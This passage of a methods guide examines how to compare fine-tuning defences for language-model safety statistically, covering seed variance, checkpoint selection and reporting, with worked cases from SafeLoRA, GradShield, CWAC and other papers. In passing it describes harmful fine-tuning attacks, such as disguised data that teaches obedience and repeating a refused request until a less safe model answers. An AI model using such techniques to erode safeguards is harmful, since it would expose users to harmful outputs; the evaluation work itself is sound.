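They use the result to test whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier. If it is, a straight line can separate the achievable set from the region of all results that would improve on the algorithm. The test rejects the algorithm's place on the frontier if the estimates rule out such a line by more than chance would explain, in which case a better alternative exists. Failing to reject does not prove that the algorithm is on the frontier. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari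 and Velez, 2026) extends the theory to cases where some outcomes are missing, such as repayment by people who were refused a loan, and constructs a confidence set for the frontier.

Assuming convexity is reasonable there because the set includes every possible decision rule, even rules that decide partly at random. Four fine-tuned models give four points with nothing between them. A developer could fill the gaps by sending each request to one of two models at random. If 40% of requests went to A1 and 60% to A3, the average skill would be 66% and the average harmful-response rate 14%.

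This would change which models count as good. Suppose A2 had 66% skill and a harmful-response rate of 15%. None of the other three models of method A would dominate it, but the mixture of A1 and A3 would. A convex analysis would therefore reject the best single model for someone who needs 66% skill. Few developers would want the mixture, because they would have to run two models. An attacker could also repeat a refused request until the less safe model received it.

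The randomness in Liu and Molinari's theory also has a different source, since it comes from a limited sample of people rather than from retraining. The theory could suit a developer who combines a few finished models at random and wants an uncertainty band for the combined frontier, but it does not replace repeated sweeps when comparing training methods.

### Choosing an analysis for the claim

| Claim | Suitable analysis |
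| --- | --- |
| These finished models are the best of those plotted | Resample the prompts and redraw the frontier |
| Method B is safer at 70% skill | Interval for the gap at 70% across sweeps |
| Method B reaches a stated target more often | Fisher's test on the number of sweeps that reach it |
| The methods differ somewhere on the plot | Permutation test on the largest attainment gap |
| Method B is better on average over a stated range of results | Hypervolume, with the reference point and settings fixed in advance |

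A team that claims B is safer than A at every skill level from 60% to 70% doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because it drops the claim if any test fails. It can use an ordinary one-sided 5% test at each planned level and require all of them to pass. The same rule applies to a claim that B beats A on both skill and safety at one setting. If the team instead claims that B is safer at some levels, picked because B happened to do well there, it needs the wider simultaneous intervals.

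When frontiers cross, neither method is better for everyone, and which one wins overall depends on how much weight each part of the plot gets. Fonseca and Fleming expected such comparisons to usually find several good approaches rather than a single best one. López-Ibáñez and colleagues show the crossing by plotting the difference between the two attainment functions at every target, with a separate panel for each method's advantages. They had 25 runs per algorithm and showed only differences above 20 percentage points. With five sweeps, a single sweep can change a method's attainment function by 20 points, so a plot with that cut-off would show a lot of noise.

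The point where the frontiers cross is also uncertain. In the example, the medians cross between 60% and 70% skill, but A's advantage at 60% was not significant after correction, and the largest gap was not significant in the whole-frontier test. The team could treat the crossing as a hypothesis, choose one target skill level on each side of it, and then train new sweeps to compare the methods at those two levels.

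## Judging a published comparison and reporting a new one

Many published tables give one score per method, with no error bars or results for individual prompts. A reader who knows how many prompts each test used can still calculate the sampling error from the choice of prompts, and can use the spread between training seeds measured in other studies to judge whether retraining might change the result.

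### Rereading a table without error bars

These steps need only the paper and a calculator:

1. Multiply each percentage by the number of prompts or questions. If the answer is not close to a whole number, the test had a different size or the score is an average.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap from the two rates, treating them as independent. If both methods answered the same prompts, the true error is usually smaller.
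3. Find out how many training runs are behind each score, and what any error band covers.
4. Work out how large the standard deviation between runs would have to be to make the gap insignificant, and compare that with measured spreads.
5. Check how the researchers chose the settings and checkpoints, and whether both methods had the same number of attempts.
6. Write down the strongest claim that is left, which may be about two checkpoints and not two methods.

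For one run of each method, the break-even standard deviation in step 4 is:

√(((gap/1.96)² − SE²)/2)

SE is the standard error from step 2. With r runs of each method, the break-even value is √r times as large.

### LoRA and SafeLoRA on school mathematics

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which adjusts a model after LoRA training. SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model to find the direction in which safety training moved the weights. It then projects onto this direction any LoRA update that points too far away from it.

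These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with the counts from step 1:

| Version | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,319 | Harmful-response rate | Harmful out of 1,840 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.94% | 606 | 5.11% | 94 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 903 | 6.93% | 127 or 128 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 894 | 3.18% | 58 or 59 |
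| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73% | 656 | 2.50% | 46 |

Two of the harmful-response rates do not match a whole number of responses, perhaps because a few responses had no valid label. The difference is too small to matter here.

LoRA answered nine more questions correctly than the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, a gap of 0.7 points with a standard error of 1.8. The gap is well within test noise, but this doesn't show that SafeLoRA preserves accuracy, because the 95% interval for its accuracy relative to LoRA runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.9.

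The safety gap is 3.75 points, which is 5.2 times its standard error of 0.72. The true standard error could be larger if some prompts tend to fail together, but it would have to be 2.7 times as large for the gap to stop being statistically significant. Miller compared the two standard errors on three skill tests, and only one had a ratio that high. The chosen SafeLoRA checkpoint therefore almost certainly gets fewer harmful labels from Llama Guard than the chosen LoRA checkpoint.

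Judging whether SafeLoRA is the safer method requires knowing how much results vary between runs, but the paper reports no repeated runs. The shaded bands on its training curves show the standard deviation across four LoRA settings, not across seeds.

The break-even standard deviation is 1.25 points. Seed spreads in other experiments were typically 2 to 3 points, enough to undo the result. But Fraser and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 3 points comes mainly from models that complied with most harmful requests, and a rate near 5% has less room to vary. Nobody has tested on refusals whether a new seed shifts the log-odds of a harmful response by the same amount at every rate. If it does, a spread of 2.8 points near 78% corresponds to about 1 point at LoRA's rate and half a point at SafeLoRA's, and the gap would still be 2.7 standard errors.

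SafeLoRA also starts from LoRA checkpoints, so a lucky seed can help both methods. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, the break-even value would rise to 1.8 points. The correlation could be much lower, because the two chosen checkpoints may come from different runs.

The selection rule is fair for this pair of rows because Vishnubhotla and colleagues took the most accurate of 20 checkpoints for each method. Selection therefore biases only the accuracies, and by a similar amount for both methods. In the safest SafeLoRA row, selection biases the 2.50% because it is the lowest of 20 scores on the same prompts.

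### The same comparison on other tasks

The rest of the table is more informative about the method than any assumption about seeds. It includes the same model and the same selection rule on three other tasks:

| Task | LoRA, harmful rate | SafeLoRA, harmful rate | Change with SafeLoRA | Size in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.93% | 3.18% | −3.75 points | 5.2 |
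| Science10k (science reasoning) | 3.62% | 6.72% | +3.10 | 4.3 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 6.51% | 5.17% | −1.34 | 1.7 |
| BoolQ (reading, true or false) | 7.78% | 10.02% | +2.24 | 2.4 |

SafeLoRA was safer on mathematics but less safe on Science10k by almost as much, and the average change over the four tasks is close to zero. ARC and BoolQ are weaker evidence because they can produce one-word responses that the judge may score incorrectly, which is less of a concern for mathematics and Science10k.

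SafeLoRA may really help on some tasks and harm on others, or the scores may vary a lot with the run and the chosen checkpoint. If this variation explained all the disagreement between tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be about 2.2 points, well above the break-even value, though four tasks give only a rough estimate. Under either explanation, the mathematics result does not support a general claim that SafeLoRA makes this model safer when developers choose checkpoints by accuracy.

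The whole table gives stronger evidence about accuracy than the mathematics row alone. Across the two Llama models and four tasks, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint scored below LoRA in seven cases and tied in one. A sign test on those seven cases gives a p-value of 0.016. The cases are not fully independent, because the two models answered the same questions, but the pattern supports the paper's conclusion that SafeLoRA lowers the skill of Llama models.

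### Nine papers from 2026

Most of the nine papers compared below come from searches of arXiv, a preprint server, for papers posted since June 2025 on methods that preserve or restore safety after fine-tuning. Three cover related problems. *ShallowDefend* and the DACE paper by Yu and colleagues are about training models to resist attacks, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* is about deliberately harmful fine-tuning. The nine papers are not a random sample, so the number with each verdict does not show how common that verdict is in the field.

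*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for training data. The filter calculates the weight update each example would cause, scores the example on whether that update would make the model less likely to refuse a harmful prompt, and removes the examples with the worst scores. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CWAC, which limits changes in the weights and in the internal activity linked to refusals. The table shows how these two papers and two others measured safety.

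| Paper | Harmful prompts | Seeds and intervals | Choice of settings | Gap between the two best methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840 | No repeated runs or intervals | Most accurate or safest of 20 checkpoints | 3.75 points on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 | Standard deviation over five seeds in one experiment | Fixed training settings, with SafeLoRA at its defaults | 6 to 7 points in the two experiments where GradShield came first |
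| Peng and colleagues | About 2,460 | No repeated runs or intervals | Fixed learning rate and epochs; one CWAC setting varies without a stated rule | 8 to 10 points, averaged over three tasks |
| *ShallowDefend* | 3,738 dialogues | 95% intervals for the dialogues, not for retraining | Same training data for every method | 7.7 points on Qwen3-8B |

### Seed spreads with harmful training data

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. In the experiment with five seeds, the harmful examples taught the model to see itself as an obedient assistant without containing openly harmful content. The spreads were far larger than those measured after harmless fine-tuning:

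| Protection | Average harmful-response rate | Standard deviation across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 11.6 points |
| SafeLoRA | 62% | 28.6 |
| Llama Guard as a data filter | 53% | 25.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 29% | 13.5 |
| BackdoorAlign (safety examples with a secret prefix) | 11% | 16.6 |
| SafeInstr (100 added safety examples) | 8% | 3.6 |
| GradShield | 1% | 0.8 |

GradShield's lead over SafeInstr is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 11.4, so it is larger than seed noise. Its lead over BackdoorAlign is 10 points, but the standard error is 7.4 because BackdoorAlign's results varied widely. SafeLoRA's advantage over no protection is 13 points, with a standard error of about 14. With one run of each, SafeLoRA could easily have looked 30 points better or worse than it is on average.

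These intervals treat the 100 prompts as fixed. Treating them as a sample of harmful requests in general could raise the standard error of the gap between GradShield and SafeInstr from 1.6 to as much as 3.3 points. At 3.3 points, the 7-point lead would be close to the threshold for significance.

The paper's other tables report no measure of spread. With openly harmful examples in question-and-answer form, GradShield had one harmful response in 100 and the Llama Guard filter had seven. Hu and colleagues call this significantly better, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.065. With a different set of toxic examples, SafeInstr had no harmful responses and GradShield had six, for a p-value of 0.03. GradShield therefore did not outperform every rival in every experiment, although the abstract suggests it did. In the first experiment, it was clearly better than no protection, with 1% harmful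 responses compared with 98%.

The harmful-response rate also depends on a list of phrases, because a response counts as a refusal if it contains any of them. The list includes "do not", which could easily appear in harmful instructions. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the responses, and its average grades broadly agree with the rates.

Skill is harder to judge because each test had only 100 cases. GradShield scored 87% on school mathematics and the unprotected model scored 83%, but the standard error of that 4-point gap is 5 points.

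*DataRx* found that mixing random safety examples into the training data gave very inconsistent results across models and safety tests. SafeInstr's results in the GradShield paper suggest that much of this inconsistency could be real. Its harmful-response rate was 0% with the toxic examples and 93% with the openly harmful questions and answers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### Two different scores for the same method

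Peng and colleagues tested CWAC on four models and three tasks. Their safety test used 2,460 prompts, which keeps the prompt error small, with a standard error of about 1 point for a gap. But some of the accuracies don't pass the count check in step 1. The appendix gives 1,000 test questions for each task, so every accuracy should have at most one decimal place, yet the paper reports figures such as 95.36%. Either the tests had a different size or the figures are averages that the paper does not describe. The main text and the appendix also describe the harmful prompts differently.

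The paper happens to include a partial check on its own noise. A second table, which tests parts of CWAC separately, repeats 48 of the harmful-response rates in the main table, for the same methods, models and tasks. The two versions differ by a median of 1.5 points, but nine differ by more than 5. Some examples are:

| Method, model and task | Main table | Second table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWAC, Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 9.85% | 15.76% |
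| CWAC, Llama-3-8B, sentiment | 12.36% | 10.12% |
| ASFT, Llama-3-8B, sentiment | 14.28% | 22.87% |
| ASFT, Gemma-2-9B, school mathematics | 47.53% | 22.12% |

ASFT, a rival method, keeps weight changes close to a safe direction. CWAC leads ASFT on sentiment with Llama-3-8B by 2 points in the main table and by 13 in the second. ASFT's accuracy on school mathematics with the same model also differs between the tables, at 40% and 60%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which could come from new runs, different settings or errors in copying the results.

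CWAC's overall lead still holds after allowing for variation between training runs. Averaged over the three tasks, it beats the best rival by 7.9 to 9.6 points on all four models in the main table, and by 6.7 to 12.1 points in the second table. If the 48 differences came only from retraining, the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.7 points, mostly because of a few very large differences. The lead on any one model would then be borderline, but the lead across all four models together would hold even with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

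CWAC did not have the lowest rate everywhere, though. On news classification, another rival was safer with two of the four models.

### Gaps that chance can and cannot explain

Three more papers complete the comparison. *HyperSafe* (2026) adds a safety classifier that runs beside a fine-tuned model, refuses prompts it classifies as harmful and passes the rest to the unchanged model. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trains a model in advance to resist three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) is a survey that also runs its own test of SaLoRA, another variant of LoRA designed to preserve refusals.

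In the table below, a gap is beyond noise if it is too large to be explained by the prompt error and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, or if the paper's own repeated runs establish it. A gap is within noise if the prompt error or the variation between the paper's own runs could explain it. The remaining gaps are undecidable because judging them requires information that the scores do not contain.

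| Comparison | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWAC and its best rival | 8 to 10 points on each of four models | Beyond noise |
| HyperSafe and no protection | Below 1%, compared with 19% to 31% | Beyond noise |
| Method in *From Shallow to Deep* and ordinary fine-tuning | Average of 2.8%, compared with up to 90.9% | Beyond noise |
| DACE and MAGIC on WildJailBreak | 12.8 points, three seeds each | Beyond noise |
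| GradShield and SafeInstr, disguised harmful data | 1% and 8%, five seeds each | Beyond noise on these 100 prompts |
| GradShield and the Llama Guard filter, openly harmful data | 1 and 7 out of 100 | Within noise |
| BECON and RepNoise, 20 epochs | Scores of 25.6 and 32.3, three seeds each | Within noise |
| SafeLoRA and LoRA, school mathematics | 3.2% and 6.9% | Undecidable for the methods |
| *ShallowDefend* and its best rival, Qwen3-8B | 93.4% and 85.7% safe | Undecidable for the methods, narrowly |
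| SaLoRA and LoRA, harmless data | 99% and 95% refusals | Undecidable |

Two of the clearest results compare a method against no protection, which is much easier to beat than the best rival. HyperSafe's smallest improvement is about 18 points. Even with only 100 prompts and one run of each version, the standard deviation between runs would have to be nearly 6 points for noise to explain that improvement. The true uncertainty is probably lower, because the same fine-tuned model is tested with and without the classifier.

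HyperSafe's design also makes its effect on skill easier to measure. The fine-tuned model still answers every question that the classifier lets through, so nearly all the loss should come from questions that the classifier wrongly blocks. If it blocks 1% of 1,000 questions that the model would have answered correctly, the standard error of the loss is 0.3 points. The paper reports accuracy within 1% of the fine-tuned model's on average, and a test of ordinary size can establish such a claim for a method like this.

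*ShallowDefend* is a borderline case. Its 7.7-point lead on Qwen3-8B would be within noise if the standard deviation between runs were 2.7 points. Its scores on individual benchmarks also show why an average safety rate is not enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, the version trained without an external judge gave safe responses to 98.8% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 97.9% for the best rival, a difference within noise. The same version refused 51 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 25 for the original model, an increase of 3.3 standard errors.

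Whether the SaLoRA results are statistically significant depends on the number of prompts and the variation between runs. A difference between 99% and 95% becomes significant at about 140 prompts per version, but a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs would make it non-significant even with unlimited prompts. When 5% of the training data was harmful, SaLoRA lowered the harmful-response rate from 94–96% to 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. The spreads that Hu and colleagues found with harmful data are at least as large as these reductions, which the survey calls a measurable defence.

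Pooling results can make a comparison look more precise than it is. *SafeGene* samples 200 prompts from each of three safety tests, and one of its figures adds up the successful attacks over four fine-tuning tasks. That gives 800 responses per test but only 200 different prompts. For a single task and test with attack success rates near 40%, two models must differ by almost 10 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant.

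### What to report

Most of the uncertainty in these verdicts comes from information that the researchers had but did not publish. The table lists what a paper should publish so that others can compare two frontiers, and how fully the 2026 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, covers each item.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it | NeurIPS checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
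| The label of every response, with its prompt, run and checkpoint | Run paired tests, allow for related prompts and redraw the frontier | Asks for access to code and data, but not for labels |
| The scores of every run, including discarded ones | Estimate the variation between runs and compare whole sweeps | Asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments |
| The seeds and what each one controls | See which kinds of chance the repeated runs include | Asks which sources of variation the error bars cover |
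| Temperature, maximum response length and system prompt | Repeat the safety test | Asks for all training and test details |
| The judge's exact version and instructions, with human labels for each method | Estimate and correct the judge's errors | Does not mention judges |
| The selection rule and the number of settings tried for each method | Check for selection bias and unequal tuning | Asks how researchers chose the settings, but not how many they tried |
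| The type of interval and the source of variation it covers | Tell whether it supports a claim about checkpoints or methods | Asks for both |

The labels are the most useful item and take up little space. Two methods with four settings, five seeds and 300 prompts produce 12,000 rows. A team can publish the labels and prompt numbers without the responses, which avoids releasing harmful text.

A comparison needs an explanation of what its seeds control, because a seed may set the order of the training examples, the starting values of the LoRA weights, or the random choice of words in the responses. Using five seeds of the last kind measures only how much one model's responses vary.

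A single measure of agreement with people is not enough to assess a judge, because it doesn't show how often the judge misses harmful responses or flags safe ones. Fraser and colleagues cite a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 between the SORRY-Bench judge and people. They also helpfully report that they ran the judge at temperature 0 with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Compression can change a judge's labels, so the model's name alone does not fully identify the judge.

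The caption has to define the error bars because similar-looking bars can show different quantities. The bands in Fraser and colleagues run from the lowest to the highest of five runs. The bands in Vishnubhotla and colleagues show the standard deviation across settings, and the "plus or minus" figures in Hu and colleagues show the standard deviation across seeds.

An average over several attacks should come with the separate scores, since a method's lead may come from only one attack. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists the success rate of each of four attacks next to the average in an appendix. It also uses ordinary full fine-tuning as the baseline for methods that train all the weights, and ordinary LoRA as the baseline for methods that use LoRA. This avoids crediting a protective method with a difference that comes from LoRA.

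### What the NeurIPS checklist asks about error bars

In the NeurIPS checklist, researchers state whether their paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. To answer yes, they need intervals or tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should state the source of variation, the method of calculation and its assumptions, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Under the guidelines, they should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate, which would rule out the normal approximation for a model with two harmful responses out of 100.

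The requirement is not strict, because researchers may answer no if they give a reason. The instructions accept the cost of computing, for example. Answering no is generally not grounds for rejection, but omitting the checklist is.

A team can also answer yes on the checklist when its intervals do not support its claim. If it trains each method once and reports Wilson intervals over the prompts, it has defined its error bars correctly and named the source of variation they cover. The checklist doesn't require that source to be the one that matters for a claim about methods.

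Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, recalls that the 2021 checklist had a single question on error bars, which gave repeated experiments with different random seeds as its example. For comparisons of fine-tuning methods, that example was more useful than most of the rules that replaced it. Recht criticises the growing list of statistical rules since 2021, but accepts that it is worth checking whether a method that depends on chance gives stable results. The 2026 question no longer mentions seeds or repeated experiments, although the guidelines list the starting weights and the overall run among possible sources of variation.

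The *Reproducibility Checklist* from the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is more specific about the missing items. The items to report include the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each setting, and the criterion used to choose among the results. A reader with these three facts could settle most questions about selection bias in the papers above.

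### A sample results table

The five sweeps of methods A and B from the invented example could appear like this:

| Minimum skill | Method A, harmful-response rate | Method B, harmful-response rate | B minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.4% (5 of 5 sweeps) | 9.4% (5 of 5) | 2.0 points (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| 70% | 15.0% (5 of 5) | 14.0% (5 of 5) | −1.0 points (−5.9 to 3.9) |
| 73% | 21% (1 of 5) | 20.2% (5 of 5) | Not calculated |

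A suitable caption would be:

> For each skill level, the table shows the lowest harmful-response rate among a sweep's models with at least that skill, averaged over the sweeps that reach it. Each sweep uses one seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting LoRA weights. Both methods use the same four learning rates in every sweep. The results include the final checkpoint of all 40 runs. Skill is accuracy on 500 questions. To measure safety, each model gave one response to each of 300 harmful prompts at temperature 0.7. Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses, and people also labelled 100 per method. The last column gives 95% intervals from t-tests on the sweeps, corrected for testing three skill levels, which were fixed in advance. The intervals account for variation from retraining but not for the choice of prompts or Llama Guard's errors. Each sweep's rate is the lowest of up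 to four scores, which makes both methods look slightly safer than they are. The accompanying file gives the label for every run and prompt.

An interval for a claim about harmful requests in general also has to allow for the choice of prompts. With the example variances used earlier, this would widen the interval at 70% skill to between −6.5 and 4.5 points.
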